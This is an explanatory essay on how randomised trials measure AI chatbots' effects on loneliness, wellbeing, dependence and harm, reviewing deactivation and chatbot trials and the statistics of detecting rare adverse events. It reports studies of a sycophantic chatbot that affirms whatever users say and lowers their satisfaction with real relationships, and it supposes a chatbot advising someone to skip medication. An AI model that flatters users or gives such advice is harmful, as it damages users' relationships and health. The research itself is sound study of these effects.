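The most direct evidence on existing users comes from a trial published in November 2026, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues). The researchers used Prolific to recruit 625 Americans who spent at least 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT and were willing to give up AI assistants for $40 a week. Between May and July 2026, they randomly assigned 306 participants to stop for 14 days and 319 to stop for one day.

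Participants installed a browser extension that blocked 36 web addresses belonging to AI assistants. It also checked the list of recent conversations in their ChatGPT accounts, which would reveal messages sent from a phone. The team had to rely on participants' own reports for other companies' phone apps. Of those who answered the final survey, 81% of the two-week group and 92% of the one-day group had fully complied.

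The table gives the main results in standard deviations. Each figure is the difference between the groups in how much they changed from the start.

| Outcome | Effect of two weeks without AI | p |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loneliness | −0.10 | 0.028 |
| In-person interactions | +0.18 | 0.019 (0.037 after correction) |
| Social support | +0.10 | 0.015 (0.037 after correction) |
| Satisfaction with social contact | +0.14 | 0.053 (0.066 after correction) |

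Emotional state, broader psychological wellbeing and time spent working did not change significantly. In daily surveys, the two-week group reported dealing with more people and socialising for longer than the comparison group, and the gap grew over time. Some said they asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas instead of using AI. But when the team asked how their social lives had changed, 42% described an improvement, 42% described little or no change, and 9% described worse or mixed interactions.

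An effect of 0.10 is half of what researchers conventionally call small. Imperfect compliance probably lowered it only slightly. If the 19% who broke the rules got no benefit, the effect of full abstinence would be about 0.12. If they slipped only once or twice and still got some benefit, it would be lower than that.

The loneliness result is also only just statistically significant. Loneliness was one of three primary outcomes, and Zhao and colleagues did not correct its p-value because they had preregistered it as a separate hypothesis. With a Bonferroni correction for three outcomes, the threshold would be 0.017 and the result would not be significant. The preregistered analysis compared scores at the start and the end, but the team instead used all the survey waves and added demographic information. They report that an analysis closer to the original plan, weighted for dropout, gave an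 effect of similar size.

Two weeks after the trial, when people could use AI again, the gap in loneliness was 0.16. However, only 76% of the two-week group and 66% of the one-day group answered that survey. The two-week group had stood to earn an $80 bonus, compared with $5.71 for the one-day group, and may have felt more committed. The gap would disappear if the people missing from the one-day group were about half a standard deviation less lonely than similar people who answered, and those missing from the two-week group were no different from those who answered. A difference of 0.09 would be enough to make the gap statistically insignificant.

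Participants knew how long they had given up AI for, and those who went without it for two weeks may have wanted to report that their lives had improved. The team's explanation is that AI replaces small requests people would otherwise make of each other. This fits the increase in contact, but the contact figures are also self-reported and could have the same bias.

The trial's main limitation as evidence on emotional support is that participants mostly used ChatGPT for practical tasks, so it mainly shows the effects of giving up that kind of help. Some 84% named productivity as their most frequent purpose, a fifth had never used AI for social purposes, and only 3.2% of the conversations the team collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. Participants who did rely on ChatGPT for comfort lost practical help at the same time, and the trial can't separate the two effects. People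 who would not give up ChatGPT for $40 a week, perhaps including those who rely on it most, did not enter the trial.

OpenAI funded the payments to participants through a research grant. According to Zhao and colleagues, it had no role in the design, analysis or decision to publish, and the results do little to promote the company.

### What the social media trials add

The team borrowed its design from research on social media. Before the 2020 US election, Allcott and colleagues recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. They paid 27% of them $150 to deactivate their accounts for six weeks and the rest $25 to deactivate for one week. Because both groups deactivated, everyone saw themselves as part of a study about quitting, which makes controls less likely to drop out or answer differently. The AI trial still had uneven dropout, so the method doesn't always prevent it.

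Six weeks without Facebook improved a combined measure of happiness, anxiety and depression by 0.060 standard deviations. Six weeks without Instagram improved it by 0.041, which was not significant after correction for the study's many outcomes. The AI trial, which found null results, may have missed effects this small. If its surveys measured emotional state about as precisely as loneliness, it had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect was at least 0.13 standard deviations, more than twice the Facebook effect.

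Allcott and colleagues also found that people spent most of the time freed from Facebook, and all of the time freed from Instagram, on other phone apps. The effect of stopping therefore depends on what replaces the product. Someone who replaces ChatGPT with a friend may fare differently from someone who replaces it with a search engine.

One AI deactivation trial is unlikely to settle whether giving up AI helps, since researchers still disagree about quitting social media after many more trials. *Am I Happier Without You?*, a meta-analysis of randomised trials, found an average benefit of 0.23. Another meta-analysis, *The effects of social media abstinence on affective well-being and life satisfaction* (2025), found no significant effect on positive feelings, negative feelings or life satisfaction, and breaks of up to nearly a month did no better than shorter ones, according to PsyPost.

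### What counts as the intervention?

Unlike the tablets in a drug trial, which all contain the same dose, the chatbots in a ChatGPT trial can differ from user to user in their model, memory and instructions. All of Fang and colleagues' participants had memory and custom instructions switched on, so their chatbots diverged over the weeks.

The models also change. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and had another AI rate how much relationship-building behavior each one showed toward the user, such as joking or claiming to have feelings. The average rating rose by 0.95 points a year on a ten-point scale. If a company always served its newest model, participants who joined at the end of a year-long trial would meet a warmer chatbot than those who joined at the start.

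If a chatbot is updated during a trial, the comparison is still fair as long as the researchers recruit and measure both groups over the same dates, but the update changes what the result means. Suppose a chatbot improves wellbeing by 0.3 for the first four weeks of an eight-week trial, and then an update makes it lower wellbeing by 0.1. A questionnaire given at week eight about the previous two weeks would mostly reflect the later version. A report that "the chatbot" did slight harm would be wrong about the version used in the first four weeks.

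Researchers who recruit in stages can estimate the effect separately for people who finished before a chatbot update and people who started after it, comparing each group with controls from the same period. This requires as large a trial as testing whether a chatbot helps lonely people more than it helps other people.

### Freeze the version, or test the live product?

If a trial freezes the chatbot's version, everyone knows what it tested. Other researchers can repeat the trial, and can change one feature at a time. Kirk and colleagues did this with Llama-3.1-70B, which anyone can download and run unchanged. They made the model warmer or colder by a chosen amount by adding a fixed pattern of numbers to its internal calculations, which was harder for users to override than a written instruction. Each participant talked to one of five versions about either personal matters or politics, for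 five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The chatbot had access to earlier chats for some participants but not for others.

On a combined score for depression, anxiety and wellbeing, the warmer versions did no better or worse than the colder ones, with a margin of only 0.05 standard deviations. Memory made no detectable difference either, although participants clearly noticed it. This suggests that some differences between users' chatbots may matter little for average wellbeing over a month. They may still matter for particular people, and a larger change, such as a new model that gives better advice, might have an effect.

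A chatbot frozen for a trial may be obsolete by the time the results appear. Llama-3.1-70B was already far smaller than the leading models when Kirk and colleagues used it. Participants may also prefer the newer chatbots on their own phones, and using those would reintroduce contamination.

Testing the live product as it is updated answers the question that a user or a health service is more likely to ask. The intervention is something like "access to ChatGPT in the United States from May to July 2026". Nobody can repeat that trial exactly, and a reader two years later has to judge how much the product has changed. Deactivation trials necessarily test live products. Everyone in the treatment group stops using AI, but each person gives up a different chatbot, shaped by their own settings and history.

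A team with enough money could do both by randomly assigning people to a frozen version, the live product or their usual habits. Comparing the frozen and live groups would show whether the updates changed anything, but detecting a difference of 0.1 would take 1,600 people in each group, before any allowance for contamination. With a smaller budget, the choice depends on the claim being tested. A company that says its new memory feature reduces anxiety should test the feature on a frozen version, while one that says its chatbot is good for people should test the live product.

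## Which outcomes show that wellbeing has improved?

A company that says its chatbot is good for people has to specify what should get better. Makers of mental health apps usually offer them as help with depression or anxiety, so they can measure symptoms of those conditions. But many people who talk to ChatGPT after a bad day have no illness to treat, so a trial among them needs other measures too.

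### Where symptom scales stop working

The PHQ-9 and the GAD-7 are short, clinicians know what a score of 10 means, and researchers can use them to compare an app's effect with that of therapy or a drug. However, these scales measure how ill someone is, so a person who isn't ill already has nearly the best possible score. Researchers call this a floor effect.

Suppose a chatbot lowers everyone's PHQ-9 score by three points, or to zero if they start below three. Of 100 ordinary users, 40 start at 0, 30 at 2, 20 at 7 and 10 at 14. The average improvement is

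(40 × 0 + 30 × 2 + 30 × 3) / 100 = 1.5 points.

A trial that admitted only people with scores of 10 or more would find a benefit of three points. A trial among ordinary users would need four times as many participants to detect the benefit, if scores varied equally in both trials.

People with the same low symptom score can also have very different lives. Someone who enjoys their work and sees friends every week may score 1 on the PHQ-9, and so may someone who sleeps well but is bored and has nobody to call. If a chatbot helped the bored person find a hobby, their score would hardly change.

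Measures of positive wellbeing leave more room for improvement. Students in the Kai trial averaged about 54 out of 100 on the WHO-5 at the start, so their average could have risen by more than 40 points. In the Flourish trial, the app group did better on positive feelings but not on negative ones, so a trial that measured only negative feelings would have found no benefit.

Floor effects also occur with other outcomes. After a week of using ChatGPT, participants in the trial by Fang and colleagues averaged 1.45 on a scale of emotional dependence that runs from 1 to 5. Scores that low have little room to fall, so a trial with such participants could show that one version of a chatbot increases dependence, but not that another version reduces it.

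### Outcomes that can move apart

Researchers have measured at least six things that people might mean by wellbeing or that might affect it later.

| Outcome | Typical measure | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Symptoms | PHQ-9, GAD-7 | Gains among people who are already well |
| Positive wellbeing | WHO-5 | Whether people need the chatbot in order to feel well |
| Life satisfaction | A rating of life as a whole | Comfort on a bad evening |
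| Loneliness | The UCLA Loneliness Scale, on feeling left out or lacking companionship | Whether the companionship comes from people or from software |
| Contact with people | Hours spent in company, meals eaten alone | Whether the company is any good |
| Emotional dependence | Sadness when conversations end, a feeling of needing the chatbot | Whether the reliance does any harm |

A chatbot could improve some of these outcomes and worsen others. Imagine a man who has just moved to a new city and talks to a chatbot for an hour every evening. After a month he feels calmer, and his anxiety score on the GAD-7 has fallen by three points. But because his evenings are now bearable, he has stopped going to the running club where he was beginning to make friends. After a year he may be lonelier than if he had never installed the chatbot.

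Researchers who average all outcomes into a single score would miss changes that cancel out. If anxiety improved by 0.2 standard deviations and contact with people fell by 0.2, the average would be zero, and the researchers would report no effect.

Loneliness gives people a reason to seek company, so a chatbot that relieves it might remove that reason. In the Replika trial, Guingrich and Graziano asked people how much they wanted someone to talk to, support or company "right now". After a week, Replika users averaged 1.95 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.46 for people who played word games. The gap was similar after two weeks and had disappeared by day 21. Replika therefore did not satisfy the wish for company and may have temporarily strengthened it. Whether that would be good depends on whether it led people to call a friend or left them wanting something they couldn't get, so researchers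 would also need to record how often people called their friends.

### Relief that fades by the next day

The best evidence that chatbots ease loneliness concerns the minutes after a conversation. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uğuralp and colleagues (2024) found that an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos, journaling or doing nothing. The companion also did better than an AI assistant designed for practical tasks. They attribute the relief mainly to users feeling heard, and less to how well the chatbot converses.

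De Freitas later summarised these results in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*. Over a week of daily use, the relief persisted but did not build up from one session to the next.

A chatbot's measured effect on loneliness can depend heavily on when researchers ask about it. Suppose a woman rates her loneliness at 50 out of 100 each evening, a conversation with the chatbot lowers it to 42, and by the next morning it is back at 50. Researchers who ask her right after each conversation will record an eight-point benefit every day of the trial, while those who ask her each morning will record none.

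A questionnaire about the past two weeks should give a figure in between. If the relief lasts for one of her 16 waking hours, her average loneliness falls by

8 × 1/16 = 0.5 points,

which is too little for most trials to detect. If it lasts four hours, the average falls by two points.

An hour of comfort after an upsetting phone call may be worth having, but a company that has measured only that hour has no evidence that its users are less lonely in general.

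The immediate lift can also weaken with repeated use. Kirk and colleagues measured mood before and after each conversation in their four-week trial of warmer and colder chatbots. On average, the warmer versions left people 2.5 points more positive on a scale of 0 to 100, but this advantage shrank by about 1.5 points over 20 sessions. In the UK advice trial, the lift from chatting about hobbies disappeared within two to three weeks.

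### Trials that lasted for weeks

Several trials have tested whether repeated conversations bring any lasting change. Besides the three by Fang, Kirk and Guingrich and their colleagues, there are three newer ones. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared a chatbot that affirmed whatever users said with a neutral one. *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (UBC, 2026) describes a University of British Columbia trial that compared a supportive chatbot with a human texting partner. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports on a much larger trial in France, which the research network CESifo published.

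| Trial | People and length | Comparison | Main result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 people, four weeks | Text or voice, and different topics; everyone used ChatGPT | Loneliness and contact with people both fell slightly |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 people, four weeks | Warmer or colder chatbot; personal or political topics | Warmth made no difference to emotional or social health |
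| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 people, three weeks | Replika or word games | No significant difference in loneliness or social health |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364 people, three weeks | Affirming or neutral chatbot | Satisfaction with social life 0.20 standard deviations lower with the affirming one |
| UBC | 296 students, two weeks | Chatbot, human peer or one-sentence journal | Loneliness fell only with the human peer |
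| Osmonbekov | 12,365 people, four weeks | Personal conversations with a chatbot or ordinary life | Loneliness rose, life satisfaction and time with people fell |

The choice of outcome can change how readers interpret the ChatGPT trial. Loneliness fell, which might suggest that ChatGPT helps, but so did contact with other people, which might suggest that it isolates users. The trial can't establish either effect, because every participant used ChatGPT.

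In the first version of their paper, Fang and colleagues also reported that voice users ended up less lonely and less dependent than text users. This comparison adjusted for the time people spent with the chatbot, which undermines the randomisation. Text users averaged 4.35 minutes a day, compared with 5.56 for the neutral voice and 6.16 for the engaging one, so six minutes a day was typical for a voice user but unusually long for a text user. People who used the chatbot longer also tended to be lonelier in this trial, so the adjustment compared typical voice users with text users who were probably lonelier than average. This could make voice look better than it was.

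In a later abstract, Fang and colleagues report no significant effects of the experimental conditions. People who talked to ChatGPT for longer ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and saw less of other people, but participants chose how long to talk.

### Attachment without benefit

How much people enjoy a chatbot can also differ from how much they want more of it. Kirk and colleagues asked participants after each conversation how likeable and engaging the chatbot was, and each week how sad they felt when conversations ended. At first, participants rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 0 to 100 scale, but by the twentieth session the gap was four points. Meanwhile, sadness when conversations ended rose by about two points a week across all versions, and somewhat faster with the warmer ones. Most of the rise came in the final week, when participants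 were about to lose daily access.

The novelty faded and participants grew more attached, as would be normal in a human friendship, but they also felt less understood by the chatbot as the weeks passed, and their health did not improve. On a combined measure of loneliness and social connection, the warmer versions had an advantage of 0.04 standard deviations (confidence interval −0.02 to 0.10). People who discussed personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than people who discussed politics.

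That difference could mean that personal conversations did harm or that political ones did good. To find out, the team used a separate study in which 1,506 people from the same recruitment pool talked to the chatbot only once. A month later, their emotional health was about the same as that of people who had discussed personal matters every weekday. People who had discussed politics did slightly better than both. The team didn't randomly assign people between the two studies, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the main trial, but it suggests that a month of personal conversations had no effect on average emotional health.

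The researchers also found that 23.0% of participants became more distressed at parting while liking the chatbot less. They call this pattern a signal of dependency forming. The figure is less alarming than it sounds, because each rating can rise or fall, and if the four combinations were equally likely, 25% of people would show this one. The difference between randomised groups is more informative. About one more person showed the pattern for every 23 who had a warmer chatbot instead of a colder one, and one more for every 11 who discussed personal topics with a warm chatbot.

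Kirk and colleagues also tested behaviour by letting participants spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot at the end of the study, and 44% did. The odds were about twice as high as after a single conversation, which implies a rate of about 28% in that group. Some people may have been polite, but those who said goodbye had also reported far more sadness at parting (65.6 points, compared with 35.9), so the test seems to measure some real attachment. However, the results didn't differ clearly between the warmer and colder versions of the chatbot, partly because many people also said goodbye to the coldest one.

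In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people had 12 conversations with a chatbot about personal dilemmas over three weeks. Those who talked to an affirming chatbot felt better and more understood afterward than those who talked to a neutral one. But they rated their satisfaction with real social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to friends and family.

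The team suggests that effortless understanding from a chatbot makes ordinary friends seem less understanding by comparison. The data fit this explanation but don't establish it, because the researchers randomised the chatbot's style, not how understood people felt. Satisfaction was an exploratory outcome, and three of the four primary outcomes did not differ significantly between groups. The effect may be smaller in everyday use, because the trial used dilemmas, such as whether to end a friendship, that could make uncritical agreement especially harmful. Both groups talked to an AI, so the result does not show how either style compares with using no chatbot.

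### A supportive chatbot or a random student

The Canadian trial recruited students in their first semester, when many have left their old friends behind. Each student spent two weeks texting a randomly chosen fellow student, texting a chatbot called Sam, or writing one sentence a day in a journal. The researchers instructed Sam to listen, validate feelings and check in on the student. According to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted a fellow student and about 2% among those who texted the chatbot or kept a journal.

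These percentages show the order of the results but not their size, because a percentage change depends on how the scale is numbered. A 20-question loneliness scale runs from 20 to 80 if each answer scores 1 to 4, and from 0 to 60 if each answer scores 0 to 3. A fall from 40 to 36.4 on the 20-to-80 scale is 9%. With the same answers, the score on the 0-to-60 scale falls from 20 to 16.4, which is 18%.

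Students who chatted with Sam, the chatbot, did report less negative mood afterwards than students who journaled, the same kind of short relief that De Freitas and colleagues found. Sam also expressed more empathy than the human partners, but students showed less empathy towards Sam than towards another student. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the trial, suggests that people need to give support as well as receive it.

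There are more ordinary explanations. Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, notes that the human pairs had met briefly in the laboratory, and that a third of the students in that group exchanged contact details at the end. Those students had gained an acquaintance on their own campus who might invite them to something. Pairing students with partners at a distant university would test whether texting a person helps even when there is no chance of an invitation.

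Petrova also points out that most of the students were not very lonely to begin with. A floor effect can't fully explain the chatbot's failure, though, because students with similar starting scores improved when they texted a person. The trial could still have missed a small benefit. With about 99 people per group, it had at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference between the chatbot and the journal only if that difference was at least about 0.4 standard deviations.

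Elizabeth Dunn, the senior author, says AI companions might be more valuable to isolated people, such as some older adults. Osmonbekov mentions a pilot programme in New York in which nearly 1,000 older adults talked to a chatbot and reported less loneliness. Establishing whether the chatbot was the reason would require a randomised trial.

### Do chatbots take time from other people?

The French trial gives the most direct evidence on whether time with a chatbot displaces time with people. Participants in the chatbot group found their conversations pleasant, but they ate more meals alone and spent less time with friends and family in person. They also reported more loneliness, less satisfaction with life and slightly more depressed mood. Louis Fréget, one of the researchers, suggests that some conversations may prolong rumination and leave people less inclined to go out.

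A trial with about 6,180 people per group can detect an effect of 0.05 standard deviations, so the changes could be real but very small. The researchers also told people to have these conversations, and people who talk to a chatbot only because a study requires it may benefit less than people who want to. Still, the results agree with those of the deactivation trial, in which two weeks without AI increased time spent with others and slightly reduced loneliness.

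The smaller trials do not contradict this. Ibrahim and colleagues found no difference in time spent with others, but they compared two chatbots. Guingrich and Graziano compared a chatbot with a task that involved no AI, but their trial was far too small to detect an effect of 0.05 or 0.1.

### What a year of ordinary use adds

A trial of a few weeks may end before any harm appears from chatbot use displacing contact with other people. Someone who stops phoning a friend in March may notice nothing until September, when the friend no longer invites her anywhere. Two studies have followed people for about a year, but both were observational rather than randomised.

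Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed adults in four Western countries up to four times. People who used chatbots more for social purposes later reported more emotional isolation, measured with a single question. Chatbot use did not predict a significant decline on a broader measure of social connection, so the answer again depends on the outcome chosen. The link with isolation may be a fluke, because a single question is a noisy measure and the researchers call their analyses exploratory. But the broader measure is more stable over time, so it could be slow to show a small change.

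Feeling less connected also predicted more chatbot use later, so lonely people seem to turn to chatbots. Folk told 404 Media that the effects in both directions were small, and that other changes in people's lives could cause both loneliness and chatbot use. According to PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness*, 979 of the 2,149 participants completed all four surveys.

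Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service that offers chatbots with the personalities of fictional characters, partners or mentors. They surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who used the chatbots more intensively at the second survey spent less time with others in person, by 0.17 standard deviations for each standard deviation of use. Time in person went with higher wellbeing, by about 0.14 standard deviations. Multiplying the two gives the part of the association that runs through lost company:

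0.17 × 0.14 ≈ 0.02 standard deviations.

The part of the link between chatbot use and lower wellbeing that lower in-person interaction did not explain was about 0.06, more than twice the part it did explain. In the abstract, lower in-person interaction is nevertheless given as the main explanation. The unexplained part was not statistically significant, which makes it uncertain but does not show that it was zero.

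The researchers measured time spent with others in person only at the second survey, alongside wellbeing. Unhappy people may have withdrawn from other people first and turned to chatbots afterwards. Most of the original participants also did not take the second survey, mainly because they had left the recruitment platform, and heavy users were less likely than others to return.

The two studies suggest that chatbots could gradually make people lonelier, but neither can show that they do. Trials can test for this effect only if they measure participants' contact with other people and last longer than a month.

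### Can people judge their own wellbeing?

Nearly all of these results come from questionnaires. People who enjoy talking to a chatbot may say that it has done them good, so their answers may reflect how much they enjoyed the conversation rather than any improvement in their wellbeing.

Some evidence supports the sceptic. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three chatbots, and 54.6% chose to continue with the affirming one. Those people tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. In the Replika trial, people who saw the chatbot as more humanlike were much more likely to say it had improved their relationships with friends and family, but they showed no significantly greater change on a standard scale of social health. When Cachia and colleagues asked students what using Flourish was like, 58% described improvements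 in their overall wellbeing, but the measured advantage in flourishing over the waitlist group was only 0.15 standard deviations.

Wellbeing is partly a matter of how people feel. If a man says he has felt cheerful and rested for two weeks, no blood test or phone log can show that he is wrong. Behaviour is not a better measure of how people feel, because someone who leaves an unkind partner may see fewer people and be much happier.

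Both sides are partly right. People know better than anyone else how they have felt, but they are much less reliable about why. A trial should therefore ask people about their lives and measure the chatbot's effect by comparing groups.

The longer trials suggest that people can distinguish how much they enjoy a chatbot from how well they are doing. Participants in France enjoyed their conversations and still reported more loneliness. In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people liked the affirming chatbot but were less satisfied with their social lives. Neither result would have occurred if a pleasant conversation simply made people answer every question more cheerfully. Expectations can still bias the answers, which is a reason to use a convincing comparison rather than to stop asking people how they feel.

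Philosophers also disagree about what wellbeing is, and no trial can settle the question. Some think it consists entirely of how life feels, while others count friendship as good in itself. On the second view, a person is worse off for losing touch with everyone, even if they feel fine. Researchers who report both feelings and contact with people let readers on either side draw their own conclusions.

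### What to measure, and when

The evidence supports a short list of four outcomes.

| Outcome | Measure | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main outcome | WHO-5 for the general public; PHQ-9 or GAD-7 for people who start with a score of 10 or more | Start, four weeks, three months |
| Loneliness | A scale with several questions | Start, four weeks, three months |
| Contact with people | Hours spent with others and meals eaten alone in the past week | Start, four weeks, three months and, if possible, a year |
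| Emotional dependence | Distress at losing access, with a behavioural test such as the goodbye | One week, four weeks and just after access ends |

Life satisfaction is a reasonable addition to a very large trial, but it overlaps with the WHO-5 and probably changes more slowly. Mood straight after a conversation can help explain a result, but it shouldn't count as evidence of lasting improvement. For the same reason, researchers should send the questionnaires at a fixed time, regardless of when someone last used the chatbot.

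Four weeks is a sensible minimum for a trial. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the warmer chatbots appealed most at the start and distress at parting rose most in the last week, so a two-week trial would have made the chatbots look better. The case for follow-up at three months and a year is weaker, because it depends on the possibility of slow displacement and on studies without randomisation. But a trial that stops after a month can't show whether a benefit lasts longer than that.

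Dependence should be assessed separately, because people without a chatbot can't be distressed at losing one. Researchers can compare dependence between versions of a chatbot, or follow it over time within one group.

The team should register one main outcome and say in advance how it will interpret the others. For example, it could commit to claiming that a chatbot improves wellbeing only if WHO-5 scores rise and the results rule out a fall of more than 0.1 standard deviations in contact with people. Ruling out such a fall takes about 1,600 people per group, even if the chatbot has no effect on contact.

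## Can these trials detect harm?

Even a trial that measures the right outcomes usually reports averages, and an average can hide people who got worse. Suppose 100 people use a chatbot for a month. Ninety of them improve by two points on the PHQ-9, and the other ten get worse by six points. The average improvement is

(90 × 2 − 10 × 6) / 100 = 1.2 points.

If the comparison group stayed the same, the researchers would report a small benefit, similar to that of an unguided app, even though one chatbot user in ten had become considerably more depressed. They would notice this only if they counted the people who got worse in each group.

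### How many people get worse

A person's score can rise by a point or two just because they slept badly before answering. Researchers therefore look for reliable deterioration, a rise too large to put down to measurement error. The usual threshold is

1.96 × SD × √(2 × (1 − r)),

where SD is the standard deviation at the start and r is the questionnaire's reliability, meaning how closely people's scores agree when they answer it twice. For the PHQ-9, with a standard deviation of 5 and a reliability of 0.84, the threshold is 5.5 points. Scores are whole numbers, so a person has to get worse by at least six.

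*Is self-guided internet-based cognitive behavioural therapy (iCBT) harmful?* (Karyotaki, Kemmeren and colleagues, 2018) applied this method to the individual scores of 3,805 participants in 13 trials of web-based depression programmes used without a therapist. Reliable deterioration occurred in 5.8% of people with a programme and 9.1% of those in the comparison groups. *Digital cognitive behavioural therapy to reduce suicidal ideation*, which pools several trials, and *Effects of a Self-Guided Transdiagnostic Smartphone App on Patient Empowerment*, a trial of a single app, report results in the same direction.

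| Evidence | Got worse with the product | Got worse in the comparison group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Web programmes for depression, 13 trials | 5.8% | 9.1% |
| Digital programmes for suicidal thoughts, pooled trials | 2.8% | 5.1% |
| Single app, PHQ-9 after eight weeks | 7.9% | 13.0% |
| Single app, PHQ-9 at follow-up | 9.0% | 10.1% |

The rows use different definitions of getting worse, so only the two figures within a row are comparable. In the UK advice trial, where everyone talked to an AI, 6 to 8% of people in each group got worse.

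The lower rates in the product groups are reassuring, but they don't rule out harm to some people. Of 1,000 people like those in the 13 trials, 91 would deteriorate without a programme. If a programme prevented 50 of those cases and caused 17 new ones, 58 people would deteriorate, the same 5.8% that Karyotaki and colleagues found. A trial measures only the net change, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the programme.

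Comparing a product with a waitlist may exaggerate its safety as well as its benefit. *Internet-Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Generalized Anxiety Disorder in Nationwide Routine Care* cites a meta-analysis in which 17.4% of people on waitlists deteriorated.

Dropout is a bigger problem for counting harm than for measuring an average benefit, because a few missing people can change a small count. In one trial in *Internet- and mobile-based anxiety and depression interventions for children and adolescents*, one young person in the programme group (3%) was known to have deteriorated. Counting the missing participants as worse raised this to four (12.1%). In the trials that Karyotaki and colleagues pooled, 28% of people in the programme groups and 22% in the comparison groups gave no final score. If the missing people in the comparison groups fared like the rest of their group, the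 programmes' advantage would disappear if about 17% of the missing programme users had deteriorated. Among programme users who answered, 6% had. That is a large difference, but people who feel much worse may well stop answering surveys.

Trials must be large to compare rates of even common kinds of deterioration. Detecting a rise from 6% to 8% requires about 2,550 people per group, more than six times as many as detecting a typical small benefit of 0.2 standard deviations.

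### What trials record as an adverse event

Questionnaires miss some of the worst outcomes, such as hospital stays, so trials should also record adverse events. An adverse event is any unfavourable medical occurrence during a trial, whether or not the product caused it. Under the international definition given in *Bridging the gap from medical to psychological safety assessment*, an adverse event is serious if it leads to death, disability or a hospital stay, or would have without preventive action. In mental health trials, adverse events can include new symptoms. Some researchers also count a failure to improve, because the product may have kept the person from a treatment that works.

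In the Limbic trial of a chatbot, participants reported any health problem each week, from an infection to a panic attack, and clinical researchers read the reports. McFadyen and colleagues found that 37% of the app group and 38% of the workbook group reported at least one event, and none of the events was serious. Since the rates were similar, the app probably didn't cause a large share of the events. But the margin of error on the difference is about eight percentage points, so the app could have caused an event in several people out of every hundred.

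Few trials check for harm this thoroughly. *How have contemporary studies evaluating self-help digital mental health interventions* (Munir, Dallison and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies of self-help products for young people. Only 12 described how they had looked for adverse events, and eight reported them as an outcome. The paper also cites an earlier review of trial registrations, in which only half of the entries for products with remote or no human support mentioned adverse events.

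Trials of generative chatbots have the same gap. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (2026) covers 21 therapy chatbots and reports formal monitoring of adverse events in only two studies, those of Woebot and Therabot. None of the studies defined what counts as an adverse event for a generative chatbot. If a chatbot encourages someone to skip their medication and the person ignores the advice, one team might record an adverse event and another might not.

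A report of "no adverse events" is therefore hard to interpret. *The Safety of Digital Mental Health Interventions* found seven studies that made this claim, and all seven had described something that qualified as an adverse event, such as worsening symptoms. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* found no report of a serious event attributable to a chatbot, but many of the studies it covers did not report on adverse events.

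Asking participants about more kinds of harm produces higher reported rates. *Treatment Without Cost?* cites one study of an internet programme in which 8% of participants described negative effects, and another in which up to 52% reported a given problem. The complaints included pressure to keep up and shame about using the programme. These complaints matter to users, but counting them together with hospital stays gives little information about safety.

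### Why rare harms need enormous trials

Suppose a trial gives 1,000 people a chatbot, monitors all of them carefully and finds no serious event. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no event among n people is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np).

If serious events occur at a rate of p per person, the chance that a trial of n people has none falls to 5% when np is about 3. A trial with no serious events is therefore compatible with any rate up to about 3/n, which for 1,000 people is 3 in 1,000. If ten million people use a chatbot for emotional support, that rate would mean 30,000 serious events. The Limbic trial, with 322 people in its app group, is compatible with a rate of up to 9 in 1,000.

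These limits concern all serious events, including those that would have happened anyway. To find out whether a chatbot causes any, researchers need a comparison group, and that takes far more people. Suppose 1 person in 1,000 has a serious event without the chatbot and 2 in 1,000 have one with it. For 80% power, the number needed per group is

n ≈ 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₂ − p₁)²

= 7.85 × 0.002995 / 0.001² ≈ 23,500.

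The 7.85 is the square of 2.8, the number used to derive the 16/d² rule. If a quarter of participants dropped out, the team would have to recruit more than 31,000 per group. Even a trial as large as the French one, the largest chatbot trial described so far, could reliably detect an increase from a rate of 1 in 1,000 only if the rate more than tripled.

With 1,000 people per group, the chatbot would cause one extra event on average, usually too few to distinguish from chance. Even though the chatbot doubles the risk, its group would have no more events than the comparison group about 39% of the time.

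A meta-analysis could reach the necessary size by combining many small trials, but only if they all recorded the same events in the same way. Birk and colleagues point out that digital mental health trials still have no agreed framework for this, whereas drug trials follow strict rules.

### The people and replies that trials leave out

Researchers can't ethically look for harm by giving an untested chatbot to people in crisis. Five of the studies in *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation* excluded people with suicidal thoughts, and Therabot's researchers also excluded people with mania or psychosis. If harm is concentrated among these people, a trial that excludes them will miss most of it.

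Suppose 2% of a chatbot's users are in crisis, and it seriously harms 40 in 1,000 of them but only 0.2 in 1,000 of everyone else. The overall rate is

0.02 × 40 + 0.98 × 0.2 ≈ 1 in 1,000.

A trial that excludes people in crisis would leave out one user in 50 but four fifths of the harm, so it would measure a harm rate of 0.2 in 1,000.

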